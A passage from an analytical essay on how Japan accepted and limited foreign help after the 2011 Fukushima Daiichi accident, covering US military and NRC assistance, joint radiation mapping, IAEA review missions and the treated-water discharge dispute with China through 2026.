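- Training. A Marine Corps unit that specialises in chemical, biological and radiological incidents came from the United States to train the SDF troops working near the reactors. It began to leave on 26 April.

It is harder to say which of these Japan asked for. General Oriki's request was broad, and he made it when the tsunami was the obvious disaster. The clearest specific request for reactor equipment was for robots, which Japan requested through the IAEA. Nishihara includes robots in his list of American help. Japan evidently accepted the pumps, trucks and water, but the American accounts of what US forces supplied do not show who first suggested it.

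The sources give more detail about what the US military delivered than about how Japan used it. The Congressional Research Service says that the water sent by barge was for cooling the reactors, but not how much of it reached them. An April 2011 editorial in The Japan Times confirms that Japan received the pictures from the Global Hawk. It also says that the Marines "assisted at the nuclear plant", but the Congressional Research Service, which is more specific, describes them only as trainers.

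Japan may not have needed everything the Americans could send. A team of nine Americans came to assess the disaster area, including the plant, while 450 specialists in radiation and disaster management prepared to follow. Nishihara counts only about 150 "nuclear crisis fighters" among the American troops who took part.

Japan accepted pictures of its wrecked reactors from American spy planes, even though the Americans would see them too, whereas Moscow in 1986 declined an American helicopter system for mapping contamination. Japan had less to lose than the Soviet Union, because it was an ally that already shared defence information with the United States, and the Americans already knew the design of the reactors.

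### How fear of radiation limited the help

Radiation also affected what the Americans were willing to do. Early in the operation, the *Ronald Reagan* and the ships with it moved to a position about 180 nautical miles from the plant because of radiation. Three ships carrying Marines went first to the Sea of Japan, on the other side of the main island, partly to avoid radiation and partly because of debris in the water. They reached the northeastern coast about a week after the tsunami. American and Japanese forces planned a joint helicopter water drop on the reactors but called it off as the radiation hazard grew.

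These precautions delayed some of the relief but did not stop it. The *Ronald Reagan* continued to fly supplies to survivors, and the Marines later cleared ports and schools. But the Americans were also considering how to evacuate their own people. Between 9,000 and 10,000 family members of US personnel left Japan, and the American commander in the Pacific used a planning figure of 87,300 for a wider evacuation of US citizens from the Tokyo area. An evacuation on that scale would have needed military ships, aircraft and vehicles that Japan also needed for relief.

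At the plant, the US military mostly supplied equipment, trained Japanese troops and watched from the air, while Japanese workers and soldiers took most of the risk. This fit the Americans' promise to stay in a supporting role, but it also means that Operation Tomodachi is little evidence of whether Japan would have let foreign troops take over dangerous work inside the plant.

### How much the operation proves

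Allied troops already stationed in a country are probably the easiest foreign helpers for it to accept. Their officers know their local counterparts, and the host government has had decades to decide what the troops may do. Few states host foreign forces on the scale that Japan does, and those that do have usually accepted the political drawbacks long before any disaster.

The US also had bases in Japan during the 1995 Kobe earthquake, but Japan didn't ask for the American aircraft carrier, so the bases alone don't explain the 2011 operation. By 2011 the two militaries had trained together for longer, the SDF could act faster, and the disaster was much larger. All three differences probably mattered, but we can't tell from two earthquakes how much each contributed.

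The request is also weaker evidence about how states respond to nuclear accidents than it might seem. Japan declared its nuclear emergency that same evening, but the relief operation that the SDF asked the Americans to support was mainly for tsunami victims. Japan would almost certainly have made the request even if the reactors had survived, and it might have asked only for specialists and equipment if they had failed without a tsunami.

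The US military might not respond the same way even to another tsunami. In The Japan Times' *Operation Tomodachi a huge success, but was it a one-off* (2012), American officials and policy experts warn that the operation depended on unusual conditions, which could be entirely different if the next disaster came when the region was less secure. US forces also had to defend Japan during the relief operation, and the *George Washington* waited off the south of the country for that purpose.

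### Relief work and the argument over the bases

The American bases were controversial in Japan, especially in Okinawa, the southern island prefecture that hosts many of them. Critics saw the relief operation partly as a campaign to win support for keeping the bases. The Nation's *Disaster Militarism* argues that such operations, including Tomodachi, legitimised the American military presence and softened its image. In *Are Japan and the United States "true friends"?* (2012), Yumi Kanazaki, a Japanese editorial writer, questioned the language of friendship. She noted that a comic-book version of the Japanese government's defence white paper had thanked the Americans in a chapter called "Real Friends".

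The critics had a point. Some of the first Marine helicopters came from Futenma, an air station in Okinawa that the two governments had spent years trying to relocate. The two countries' foreign and defence ministers said in *Cooperation in Response to the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Clinton, Gates and colleagues 2011) that American participation in local disaster drills strengthened relations with the communities around the bases. Japanese supporters of the alliance also drew political conclusions. Nishihara wanted the government to "seize the moment" and give the SDF a wider role and a larger budget.

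The American help was real, whatever the United States hoped to gain from it. The Japanese military had asked for it on the first evening, and survivors needed water and open harbours. A political motive could even make help more dependable, because it gives the helper its own reason to come.

If the operation was meant to win over opponents of the US bases, it had limited success. Wada cites a December 2011 poll in which 94 percent of Japanese respondents appreciated the operation, but only 35 percent called relations with the United States good and 41 percent called them poor. In the same poll, 82 percent thought the lack of progress in moving the Futenma air station was harming the relationship. Wada judged that the operation had not done enough to change how people in Okinawa saw the US forces.

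## American nuclear specialists in Tokyo

The American armed forces supplied pumps, water and aerial pictures for Fukushima Daiichi, but much of the American advice on the reactors came from civilians. The first two came from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, and travelled with a USAID disaster team. Both were experts on boiling-water reactors, the type at the plant. According to Basalla and colleagues, the head of USAID decided within 24 hours of the earthquake to include NRC staff.

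Sources disagree about when the two arrived. The NRC's *Japan Incident Response After Action Report* (2011) dates an advance party's arrival in Tokyo to 12 March, while Aoki says the disaster team arrived on 13 March. The time difference probably explains this, because the NRC recorded its other times in US Eastern time, 14 hours behind Tokyo. If the plane landed in Tokyo before 2 p.m. on 13 March, it was still 12 March in Washington. So they probably arrived on 13 March, Tokyo time, by which point Unit 1 had already melted down.

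The two experts set out before Japan formally asked for help with the reactors. The NRC had started its assistance at the request of the American embassy. On 14 March the NRC announced, in *Japanese Government Asks for Assistance with Reactor Events* (2011), that Japan had formally asked the United States for help, including technical advice. Nine more NRC staff arrived on 16 March and worked from the embassy, while about 415 colleagues in the United States took part in the response.

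Cleveland's *Mobilizing Nuclear Bias* (2014), which draws on interviews with officials and on released American records, reproduces the guidance the NRC gave its staff in Japan on 14 March. The NRC thought that asking for help must have been "an extremely difficult decision" for a country with so much nuclear expertise of its own. It told staff to avoid confrontation, not to question past actions, and to say nothing that might undermine Japanese authority. It also reminded them that the Japanese would remain the best informed about their own plant. That was a reasonable assumption, but within two days the Americans were openly doubting what the Japanese told them.

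### A place in the prime minister's office

Also on 14 March, Ambassador Roos asked to station American nuclear experts in the prime minister's office. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, refused. In May 2012, a member of the parliamentary commission investigating the accident cited American documents about the offer, and Edano testified, "From the viewpoint of Japan's sovereignty, I declined", according to AFP's *Japan refused US offer of nuclear experts in PM office* (2012). He added that arrangements for sharing information had been going badly, and that both he and the Americans were frustrated.

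Japan formally asked for help within about a day of refusing to let American specialists work in Prime Minister Kan's office, though it is unclear which came first. So it wanted their advice at the time, but didn't want them that close to the prime minister. They could answer questions and make suggestions from the embassy, but in Kan's office they would also have seen how much he knew and how he was getting on with TEPCO.

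Edano did not explain what he meant by sovereignty. He may have worried that the Americans would influence decisions, or that the public would think they were making them. Both worries had some basis. Cleveland argues that if TEPCO had abandoned the plant, the United States would have taken the technical lead, with Japanese troops doing the work so that Japan still appeared to be in charge. He calls this beyond doubt, which is too strong for something that never happened, but some of the American officials and officers he interviewed evidently saw the accident this way.

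AFP also mentions a Japanese press report that the government had turned down an even earlier American offer, of technical support for cooling the fuel. If that is true, the refusal was brief, since Japan was asking for help with cooling by 14 March.

According to Cleveland, TEPCO also invited the NRC to join its emergency operations centre, but senior TEPCO officials withdrew the invitation after the NRC had organised staff to move into the company's headquarters. Cleveland gives no reason for this, and sovereignty is a less obvious explanation for a private company than for a government. The Americans took the withdrawal as one more sign that TEPCO was disorganised and divided.

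### What Washington could not find out

The United States wanted to be near the centre of the response because it knew so little about the accident. In the first days, according to Cleveland, its only live information was readings from fixed radiation monitors, posted on the website of Japan's science ministry. Everything else came second-hand from Japanese agencies, which were themselves struggling to get information from TEPCO.

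The United States also had tens of thousands of citizens and troops in Japan to protect. The NRC listed its first priority during the response as assessing the radiation and advising Americans on how to protect themselves. Its second was technical assistance to the ambassador and the Japanese government, "when requested".

The Navy soon had evidence that the release was worse than the Japanese reports implied. Early in the relief operation, radiation alarms went off aboard the aircraft carrier *Ronald Reagan* about 100 nautical miles from the plant. In a call that Cleveland quotes, a Navy specialist told officials in Washington that the air contained about 30 times the normal level of radioactivity. Given what the Navy had heard about the reactors, he had not expected to detect so much even at 25 miles. At that concentration, a member of the public would reach the American limit for protective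 action in about ten hours. An admiral on the same call said the level was only two and a half times normal, but he seems to have mistaken the first digits of the measurement, 2.5, for the comparison with normal levels. Helicopter crew who had walked on the deck of a Japanese command ship came back with radioactive material on their feet.

American officials feared most that the workers would leave. On 15 March TEPCO's president told the Japanese government that the company intended to withdraw from the plant, and Kan insisted that it stay. TEPCO has since maintained that it meant to keep a small crew there, and the official inquiries did not settle the matter. A complete withdrawal could have led to further meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi and perhaps at Fukushima Daini, a second TEPCO station 11.5 km to the south.

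Cleveland partly credits American diplomatic pressure for Kan's firmness. His evidence is confidential, and his dates don't quite fit. He writes in one place that the Americans learned of TEPCO's plan on 15 March, and in another that they became convinced of it only after a radiation reading on the morning of 16 March, by which time Kan had already confronted the company. Kan also had his own reasons to refuse the plan, since his government had been arguing with TEPCO from the first night and was considering what to do if Tokyo had to evacuate.

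### Fifty miles and the Unit 4 fuel pool

At first the NRC advised Americans in Japan to follow the Japanese government's instructions. On 15 March it recommended that they stay 20 km from the plant, matching Japan's evacuation zone. The next day it extended the distance to 50 miles (80 km). Few American civilians lived in the area, but everyone in Japan could see from the new advice that the country's closest ally thought the danger was much greater than their own government did.

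The American experts were especially worried about the spent fuel pool in Unit 4. Spent fuel has to stay under water, which cools it and blocks its radiation. About three months earlier, workers had emptied the reactor for repairs and put its whole core in the pool. According to the Japanese edition of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Crisis Management* (2012), the pool held 1,331 used fuel assemblies, more than twice as many as the pool of any of the three reactors that melted down. The pool was on an upper floor of a building that had just exploded. If the pool had lost its water, the fuel could overheat and release radioactive material directly into the open air.

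TEPCO and the Japanese authorities said that the pool still contained water. Their evidence was indirect, apart from a helicopter video in which something seemed to glint like a water surface. The NRC's experts thought that the glint could be debris. Cleveland lists the signs that persuaded them the pool was dry:

- The explosion had wrecked much of the building around the pool.
- Steam had risen from the building and then stopped, as if the water had boiled away.
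- Thermal images showed hot spots.
- When helicopters dropped water on the building, it flashed into steam.
- Radiation on the ground outside fell by about 70 percent when heavy machinery cleared a path, which suggested that fuel from the pool had scattered there.

Another alarming sign came on 16 March, when a surveillance helicopter 100 metres from the reactors measured radiation of 4 sieverts an hour. An hour's exposure at that level could be fatal.

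The pool had not in fact run dry, and in November 2013 IAEA experts visited the plant to watch workers removing the fuel. The American reasoning was understandable, but most of the signs had other possible explanations. The explosion at neighboring Unit 3 the day before could have scattered radioactive debris outside Unit 4. An American expert who told Cleveland about the helicopter reading took it to mean that the reactor cores had no water on them, which would not establish whether the pool was dry. According to Cleveland, some of TEPCO's own engineers privately shared the NRC's mistaken belief that the pool was dry but feared reprisals from their superiors.

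The pool's contribution to the 50-mile advice is less clear. In an October 2011 account that Cleveland quotes, the NRC called the advice a conservative decision made with "limited and unverifiable information". It mentioned the fresh fuel in Unit 4's pool, but also the damage to the other three units, contamination away from the site, a change in the wind, and radiation at the plant that might stop the crews from working. The NRC did not admit there that it had thought the pool was dry, and by October it had good reason to prefer an explanation that did not depend on that belief.

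Cleveland also links the advice to American radiation surveys, which found a hot spot 38 km from the plant that exceeded American guidelines. But the Department of Energy's aircraft made only a test flight on 16 March and started measuring the next day. The advice is therefore very unlikely to have been based on maps from these flights, though American teams may have had other readings by then.

The maps later gave the Americans some support. The main area of contamination stretched about 80 km northwest, far beyond Japan's 20 km circle, and in April Japan extended its evacuation to places in that direction. But the maps also showed much lower doses in more densely populated areas along the coast, so a 50-mile circle was too crude as well. The NRC had been cautious partly because it had poor information, and some of that caution turned out to be useful for reasons it did not yet know.

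### The Hosono process

At first, American agencies and Japanese ministries contacted each other through many separate channels, some of them directly between Washington and Tokyo. Basalla and colleagues, who worked on the American side, recall that the Americans often wanted information about the accident, while the Japanese wanted to know what help was available. Japanese officials had little time to answer either kind of question.

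The Japanese government, in consultation with the Americans, therefore set up a single forum, the Joint Crisis Management Coordination Group, under Goshi Hosono, Kan's special adviser. American officials called it the "Hosono process". It was operating by late March. Roos, the leaders of the disaster team and representatives of other American agencies met regularly with Japanese officials led by Hosono. The Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates Japan's ministries, chaired lower-level working groups on the details, and the science ministry hosted a separate group on radiation monitoring.

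The two governments kept a shared list of requests, which showed the priority and progress of each one and the names of the Americans and Japanese responsible. Both sides updated the list before each meeting. The American disaster team had adapted it from a system it used to pass requests to the military. When that team finished its relief work at the end of April, the embassy created a new group to take over, with members from the NRC, the Department of Energy, USAID and the armed forces.

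The NRC kept its own list of requests, which it and the embassy were still trying to merge with the embassy's list in April. The version of the NRC's list in *Agenda and documents for the 2000hrs Consortium Call* (2011), papers for a 7 April conference call with American agencies and nuclear companies, gives a good idea of what Japan wanted. Several requests came from Hosono himself, and others from TEPCO and the Japanese nuclear regulator.

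| Japanese request | Position in early April |
|---|---|
| 2,100 radiation meters, 2,500 personal dosimeters and 5,100 masks against radioactive iodine | Americans had sent a list of suppliers and were waiting for Japan's decision |
| Tanks for contaminated water | The Department of Energy had found several and was arranging transport |
| Robots for measuring radiation | Shipped on 5 April |
| Ways of moving damaged fuel, and contacts with experience of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | Americans had sent options on 30 March |
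| 300 to 500 metres of water hose | Japan had cancelled the request |
| "Extinguishant / coolant (Nitrogen?)" | The NRC was still waiting to hear what this meant |

Most of this was equipment or technical advice for Japanese crews to use. Japan could withdraw a request without much embarrassment, because it was one line among dozens. The list also showed considerable confusion. The Americans had shipped pumping equipment for fresh water, then found that one set was enough and a second was in Australia. A nuclear plant in Texas offered radiation monitors, but one was contaminated, so someone had to ask TEPCO whether it could accept radioactive material.

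Some of the confusion was American. The NRC had no plan for responding to an accident abroad, and some of its staff doubted that this was its job. Others did not know whether they could share information from American reactor operators with the Japanese. On 6 April, nearly four weeks after the tsunami, American agencies were still discussing which of them should take over the lead from the NRC.

The meetings with Roos also pushed the Japanese agencies to coordinate and share more of what they knew. Aoki, who was receiving data from Japan at the time, says that important information had sometimes failed to reach senior officials. A ministry that might ignore another ministry's question would have found it harder to do so when the American ambassador was waiting for the answer. TEPCO's requests went into the same lists as the government's, so officials could see what the company was asking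 for, although the forum could not make TEPCO tell them everything. The evidence that the meetings helped comes mainly from Americans who took part in the response. But Basalla and colleagues say that the forum forced their own agencies to coordinate too, which makes their account more believable.

Hosono's forum gave the Americans much of what they had wanted from a place in the prime minister's office, because they could regularly ask questions of someone with direct access to Kan. The Japanese government chose the attendees and topics. Unlike experts in Kan's office, the Americans would not be present while he was deciding what to do.

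Japanese analysts have also judged the cooperation favourably. Heigo Sato, a leader of the Sasakawa project, called it a successful test case overall, according to Carnegie's *Managing Nuclear Crisis* (2012). The project's Japanese report says that the two sides did not share information well at first, but that the alliance can fairly be called an important reason the damage was not worse. This claim is difficult to test. All three cores had begun to melt before the nine-member NRC team landed, so any benefit must have come mostly from the later work of keeping the fuel cool, handling contaminated water and measuring the fallout.

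### Mapping the fallout from the air

The last of these was the clearest American contribution. On 14 March the White House ordered the Department of Energy to send its aerial survey team, which normally prepares for nuclear emergencies in the United States. The team mounted radiation detectors on a US Air Force helicopter and an aeroplane and flew over the countryside to record radiation from material on the ground. Other teams took soil and air samples and measured radiation at ground level. Scientists used these results to check the aerial readings and to work out which radioactive substances were present.

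Steven Johnson of the Department of Energy described the work in slides published with Sugarman's *Lessons Learned from the Japan Response*. The slides list three aims: to help the State Department advise American citizens, to help US forces carry out relief work safely and decide when military families should leave or return, and to help the Japanese government develop guidelines for protecting its public. The same flights could serve all three aims, so Japan did not lose much by being last on the list, though the team also had to spend time surveying American bases.

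By Aoki's count, the team made more than 100 flights between 16 March and 28 May. It found the contaminated area to the northwest, and also established that radiation levels were falling and that the plant had deposited no measurable new material after 19 March. Dose rates at American bases were too low to pose any known health risk, but Japan would need to monitor and perhaps restrict farming across several hundred square kilometres around the plant.

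The Americans shared the results with the Japanese government. In June 2012, Japanese officials acknowledged that the science ministry and the nuclear regulator had received early American maps in March 2011 but had not passed them on to decision-makers in the prime minister's office.

Japan had already made poor use of its own forecasts. SPEEDI, its computer system for predicting the spread of radioactive material, ran throughout the crisis, but officials did not use it to plan evacuations because they lacked data on how much the plant was releasing. Residents of Namie fled northwest, into the path of the fallout. Their mayor told Cleveland that the government had given them no information. Yet by 14 or 15 March Japan was sending SPEEDI results to the American embassy and military, while the Japanese public did not see them until 23 March.

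So information went both ways, and the Japanese government sometimes told its American helpers more than it told its own people. The forecasts would have helped the Americans judge where their troops could safely work. By early April the two countries were also sharing data to compare their computer models. The Americans held some information back too. According to the NRC papers, the Department of Energy was preparing a new forecast for Roos, which the US government would have to clear before Japan could have it.

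The United States and Japan disagreed about releasing measurements to the public. The Department of Energy published its first measurements on its website on 22 March, the day before Japan released the SPEEDI results. Aoki writes that it was difficult to get Japanese agreement, and that the United States eventually acted on its own "with tacit Japanese concurrence". He doesn't explain how Japan signalled this. Perhaps Japanese officials preferred not to approve the release but saw no point in quarrelling publicly with a country whose help they needed. It is unknown whether the American release prompted the Japanese one.

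Once American aircraft had measured the contamination, Japan could no longer decide alone when to publish the figures. This is the most worrying part of the story for a government that wants to control what people know about an accident. But publishing the measurements was good for people living under the fallout, and the Americans also needed to justify the advice they had given their own citizens.

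Japan nevertheless chose to do more of this work with the Americans. From 6 to 29 April, its science ministry and the US Department of Energy and military carried out a joint survey of 42 flights, and scientists from both countries produced the maps together. The Americans also trained Japanese crews to use the detectors and left the equipment with them. By the end, Japanese military aircraft were carrying the American instruments, and Japan could make the measurements itself.

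## IAEA missions to Japan since 2011

Four radiation specialists from the IAEA took readings in Tokyo and outlying prefectures in March 2011, while American aircraft were mapping the fallout. They had arrived with Yukiya Amano, the agency's Japanese director general, according to an IAEA notice (2011). Japan was already making far more measurements than four people could. The IAEA said in its June 2011 report to its board that its monitoring teams had helped validate the Japanese results. This gave the government foreign support for its figures when many people in Japan and abroad doubted them.

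### Amano's visit and the first teams

On 14 March, Japan asked the IAEA for "expert missions", according to an AFP report carried by ANTARA News. The next day, it asked specifically for monitoring and health experts.

Amano was in Tokyo from 17 to 19 March with offers of help from more than a dozen countries. Other governments were asking the agency about the reactors, and it depended on Japan for the answers, so he pressed Japan's leaders for faster and more detailed information, as UN News reported in *Greater openness needed on nuclear crisis, UN atomic chief tells Japan’s leaders* (2011). Prime Minister Kan promised to improve matters.

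On 21 March, Amano told the IAEA's board that two of the agency's liaison officers were working around the clock with NISA, the Japanese nuclear regulator. A week earlier, Edano had refused to let American specialists work in the prime minister's office. Japan gave up less by accepting the liaison officers, because their job was to pass on information and the regulator was further from the main decisions than the prime minister's office. By early June, Japan had sent the agency more than 950 messages, though we can't tell from the total how promptly it sent them.

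Amano told reporters that he would not visit the plant on this trip (Reuters, *IAEA chief says he will not visit nuclear plant on current trip*, 2011). When he did go in July, he said that he had wanted to go in March but "the situation didn't allow me to do so" (ENEWSPF, 2011). Hans Blix had flown to within half a mile of Chernobyl in 1986, but that was twelve days after the explosion, when the fire was out. Amano reached Tokyo within a week of the tsunami, while crews were still struggling to cool the fuel. His not visiting the plant in March is therefore poor evidence that Japan had more to hide than the Soviet Union.

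Between 18 March and 18 April, the agency sent four monitoring teams. The IAEA (2011) reported that they worked mostly between 20 and 80 km from the plant, but took some readings as close as 16 km, where they found high levels of radioactivity. Other specialists advised on food safety and on sampling seawater. In early April, experts on boiling-water reactors became the first international expert team to visit Fukushima Daiichi. Japan's narrower request in March had not mentioned the reactors, so Japan had evidently become more willing to discuss them with the agency. The IAEA mainly reported that the visit helped it understand the accident, and did not claim that the team helped with cooling.

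Japan did not invoke the 1986 Assistance Convention for any of this, according to a footnote in the same report. The IFRC, the Red Cross federation, nevertheless says the help came through the convention from the first hour. In that hour, the IAEA activated its emergency centre, which it does whether or not a state invokes the treaty.

The agency does not explain why Japan didn't use the convention. Japan may have seen no need for it, since it was already getting American help through the alliance and had obtained the IAEA experts it wanted through an ordinary request. The choice probably made little practical difference, because Japan controlled the visitors' access either way. Still, Amano told the board that the wider emergency framework dated largely from Chernobyl and needed upgrading, according to UN News' *Nuclear emergency response must be upgraded in light of Japanese crisis* (2011).

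### Mike Weightman's fact-finding mission

In late March, Japan and the IAEA began discussing a broader visit to examine the accident itself, and they agreed on the terms of reference. From 24 May to 2 June 2011, 18 experts from the agency and its member states, led by Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, toured the sites and questioned officials. His deputy came from the French regulator, and the team included specialists from China, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

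According to the IAEA's report on the mission (2011), the experts spent two days visiting three plants: Fukushima Daiichi, its neighbour Fukushima Daini, and Tokai Daini in Ibaraki prefecture. They spent much of the remaining time in meetings in Tokyo. Weightman thanked Japan for its "high level of cooperation and access" (IAEA, 2011). But the team could work only with the information Japan had ready. Its report says that all three cores had suffered severe damage and that the team received no further detail. In June, Japan published its own estimates of when each core had begun to melt.

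According to the report, the expected wave height at Fukushima Daiichi rose to 5.7 metres after 2002, but the plant's licensing documents did not change. The waves in 2011 were more than 14 metres high. TEPCO's extra defences were not enough, and the regulator had neither reviewed nor approved them. The report also explained that underestimating a flood is so dangerous because equipment that works normally on a dry site tends to fail all at once when water gets in, so a small rise in the water level can disable a plant that was safe.

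The team was more tactful about the regulator. The last of its 16 lessons was that regulators should keep their independence and have clear roles "in all circumstances". This advice applies to any country, but in Japan its obvious target was NISA, which was part of the economy ministry, the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team also recommended a follow-up to the IAEA's 2007 review of Japan's regulatory system. When the accident happened, less than four years after that review, NISA had still not checked TEPCO's tsunami defences.

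The report also praised the on-site staff, concluding that they had managed the accident "in the best way possible" given the extreme circumstances. The team's preliminary summary had called the handling of the crisis "exemplary", according to World Nuclear News' *First IAEA report on Fukushima* (2011). A year later, a commission of Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission had about six months and legal powers to obtain evidence, while Weightman had ten days, so his team may have known less. Even so, the comparison shows that a foreign review can be gentler than a domestic one.

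The IAEA published Weightman's report and presented it at a conference of ministers held in Vienna from 20 to 24 June. According to the IAEA, the ministers asked Amano to draw up an action plan on nuclear safety for the agency's member states to consider in September.

### Clean-up, dismantling and the new regulator

Japan kept inviting reviews in much the same way. The government requested a visit and agreed on its scope with the IAEA, then a team of foreign experts came and wrote a report.

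In October 2011 an IAEA team visited Japan to advise on decontamination. Its leader, Juan Carlos Lentijo of Spain's nuclear regulator, had been on Weightman's mission. The team advised the authorities not to be overcautious, since some clean-up work would do little to reduce people's exposure. Another team followed up two years later. The IAEA also reviewed the plans for dismantling the plant, twice in 2013 and again in 2015, 2018 and 2021. It published the reports on both decontamination and dismantling.

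In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator outside the economy ministry, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The IAEA reviewed the NRA in January 2016, nearly five years after Weightman's team asked for a follow-up. The review team, led by Philippe Jamet, who had been Weightman's deputy, found the NRA independent and transparent but wanted it to improve its inspections and recruit more skilled staff. The host government decides whether to publish the report of this type of review, and Japan published it.

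Some of the cooperation resembled ordinary research. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, Fukushima Prefecture worked with the IAEA on decontaminating rivers and lakes and on studying how radioactive material moves through wild animals. The prefecture also supports a training centre for the agency's emergency assistance network.

Japan's nuclear industry also had reason to welcome the IAEA because public opposition was preventing utilities from restarting their reactors. In January 2012, most of the country's 54 commercial reactors were offline, and an IAEA team was reviewing Japan's safety tests for the idle reactors. James Lyons, who had also been on the Weightman mission, led the team. PanARMENIAN.Net's *Japan asks IAEA assistance in monitoring Fukushima* (2012) reported that Tokyo wanted an international "seal of approval" to reassure the public. Japan had also asked the agency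 to open a permanent office in Fukushima.

If that was the plan, it did not work very well. Only two reactors restarted in 2012, despite large protests, and both had shut down again by September 2013. The next restart came in August 2015, after the NRA, Japan's new regulator, had approved the reactor under stricter rules. The NRA's approval seems to have mattered more than the IAEA's.

### The treated water

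Fukushima Daiichi produces contaminated water every day. Some of it has cooled the melted fuel, and some is groundwater and rain that has leaked into the buildings. TEPCO treats it with a filtering system called ALPS (Advanced Liquid Processing System), which removes most radioactive substances. ALPS can't remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because the tritium is part of the water molecules. For years TEPCO stored the treated water in tanks, which gradually filled the site.

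In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to dilute the water and release it into the Pacific over several decades. It asked the IAEA to review the plan, and the two sides signed terms of reference that July. The agency set up a standing task force of its own staff and experts from 11 countries, including China, South Korea and Russia.

Japan had good reasons to involve the agency early. As the South Korean column *누가 바다의 방사능을 측정하는가* ("Who measures the radioactivity of the sea?", Pressian, 2026) points out, TEPCO had caused the problem and would be measuring the water itself. Neighbouring countries had received poor warning of a release in April 2011. According to the same column, the government and TEPCO had promised in 2015 not to dispose of the water without the understanding of those concerned. The government may have hoped that a favourable report would win over some of the fishermen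 and foreign governments who didn't trust TEPCO.

But Japan had decided to release the water into the ocean before it asked for the review. The task force therefore examined whether the release would be safe, and did not compare it with keeping the water in tanks or evaporating it. Its July 2023 report concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a "negligible" radiological impact on people and the environment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In the foreword, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, wrote that the report neither recommended nor endorsed Japan's policy. Japan began the first release the following month.

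The agency has kept a presence at the plant since then. It and outside laboratories test the treated water before and after dilution, as well as seawater and fish. According to South Korean government figures quoted in the Pressian column, TEPCO discharged 7,852 cubic metres in the 24th release, containing about 1.2 trillion becquerels of tritium (one becquerel is one radioactive decay a second). That is roughly 150,000 becquerels per litre before dilution. After dilution, the measured level was between 159 and 232, well below TEPCO's limit of 1,500.

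### Chinese laboratories and the seafood ban

China had restricted imports of Japanese food since shortly after the accident. It banned all Japanese fishery products when the releases began in August 2023, according to Jiji Press' *China uses its Japan fisheries import ban as diplomatic card*. China's foreign ministry had already complained that Japan restricted the task force's mandate, and said the report could not serve as a green light for the releases. China also objects that Japan acted without other countries' consent. Its state news agency, Xinhua, still refers to "nuclear-contaminated wastewater" that Japan "unilaterally" discharges, as in *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026).

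In September 2024, Japan and the IAEA agreed on "additional measures" that let laboratories from other countries take part in the sampling. China agreed with Japan to join. The first visit took place that October. During the tenth visit, in July 2026, Chinese, South Korean, Russian and Swiss experts sampled diluted water at the plant, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two weeks earlier, Grossi had overseen seawater sampling nearby in person, the ministry reported in *Additional Measures under the IAEA Framework* (2026).

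The results have mostly agreed. In October 2026 the IAEA published a comparison of ten laboratories' analyses of seawater and flounder from September 2025. 日本時事新聞 reported in *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026) that the figures nearly matched, except for one Russian laboratory's tritium result. Earlier reports also found Chinese, French, South Korean, Russian and Swiss results consistent, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

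In April 2025 China's foreign ministry said that China's own laboratories had found nothing abnormal in samples from February, but that one normal result could not rule out all future risk, the Pressian column reports. China still opposed the discharge. That June, Chinese customs partly lifted the seafood ban, citing the international and Chinese sampling, according to TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan*. The ban remained for ten prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo.

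China's relaxation of its seafood ban was the clearest practical benefit Japan got from the arrangement, and it lasted less than five months. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Twelve days later, China told Japan it was again suspending seafood imports. It cited missing technical documents and public anger at her remarks, according to The Rio Times' *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (2026). Neither reason involved a new finding about the sea. The joint sampling had given Beijing a respectable reason to relax the ban when it wanted better relations, but it couldn't stop Beijing from reversing that decision.

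The quarrel was still going on a year later. Takaichi and President Xi shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 but held no bilateral talks, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026). Some reports describe the seafood suspension as an unofficial ban, and its legal status is unclear.

TEPCO has continued the releases regardless, completing the 25th on 13 November 2026 and bringing the total to about 196,000 tonnes. Its tanks still held about 1.22 million tonnes at the end of October. TEPCO plans to release about 62,400 tonnes in the current fiscal year, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Completes 7th Treated Water Release for FY 2026* (2026). At that rate, emptying the tanks would take almost twenty years, even if the plant produced no more contaminated water.

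### How independent an invited review can be

Critics say these missions lend Japan the IAEA's approval without giving the agency real independence. Japan decides when to invite the agency and has to agree to the questions. The agency also exists partly to promote nuclear energy. In late 2013, an IAEA team reviewing the dismantling of the plant advised Japan to consider controlled discharges of the water into the sea, and ten years later the agency was assessing the safety of that option.

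The IAEA answers that it judges plans against published safety standards, leaves the policy to Japan, and lets other countries check the measurements. The last point is the strongest, because Chinese and Russian laboratories have no obvious reason to cover up for TEPCO, and their governments would probably be glad to publicise a false reading.

But the checks have limits. Japan's foreign ministry says that foreign experts sampled the seawater in June 2026, but the NRA's notice, *Additional Measures under the IAEA framework* (2026), makes the NRA responsible for collecting it, so the Japanese regulator probably ran the operation and the visitors took part. The comparisons can show whether TEPCO's measurements are generally reliable, but they come too late to stop the release of a bad batch. The IAEA published its report on water sampled in June 2025 only on 30 April 2026, according to Japan's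 Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and TEPCO kept releasing water in the meantime.

The criticism is harder to answer when it concerns Japan's decision to release the water into the ocean, because the IAEA's report did not examine the alternatives and so can't show that Japan chose the best one. People who hear that the IAEA found the plan safe may easily think the agency also judged it the best option. Grossi's disclaimer in the foreword was accurate, but few members of the public are likely to have read it.

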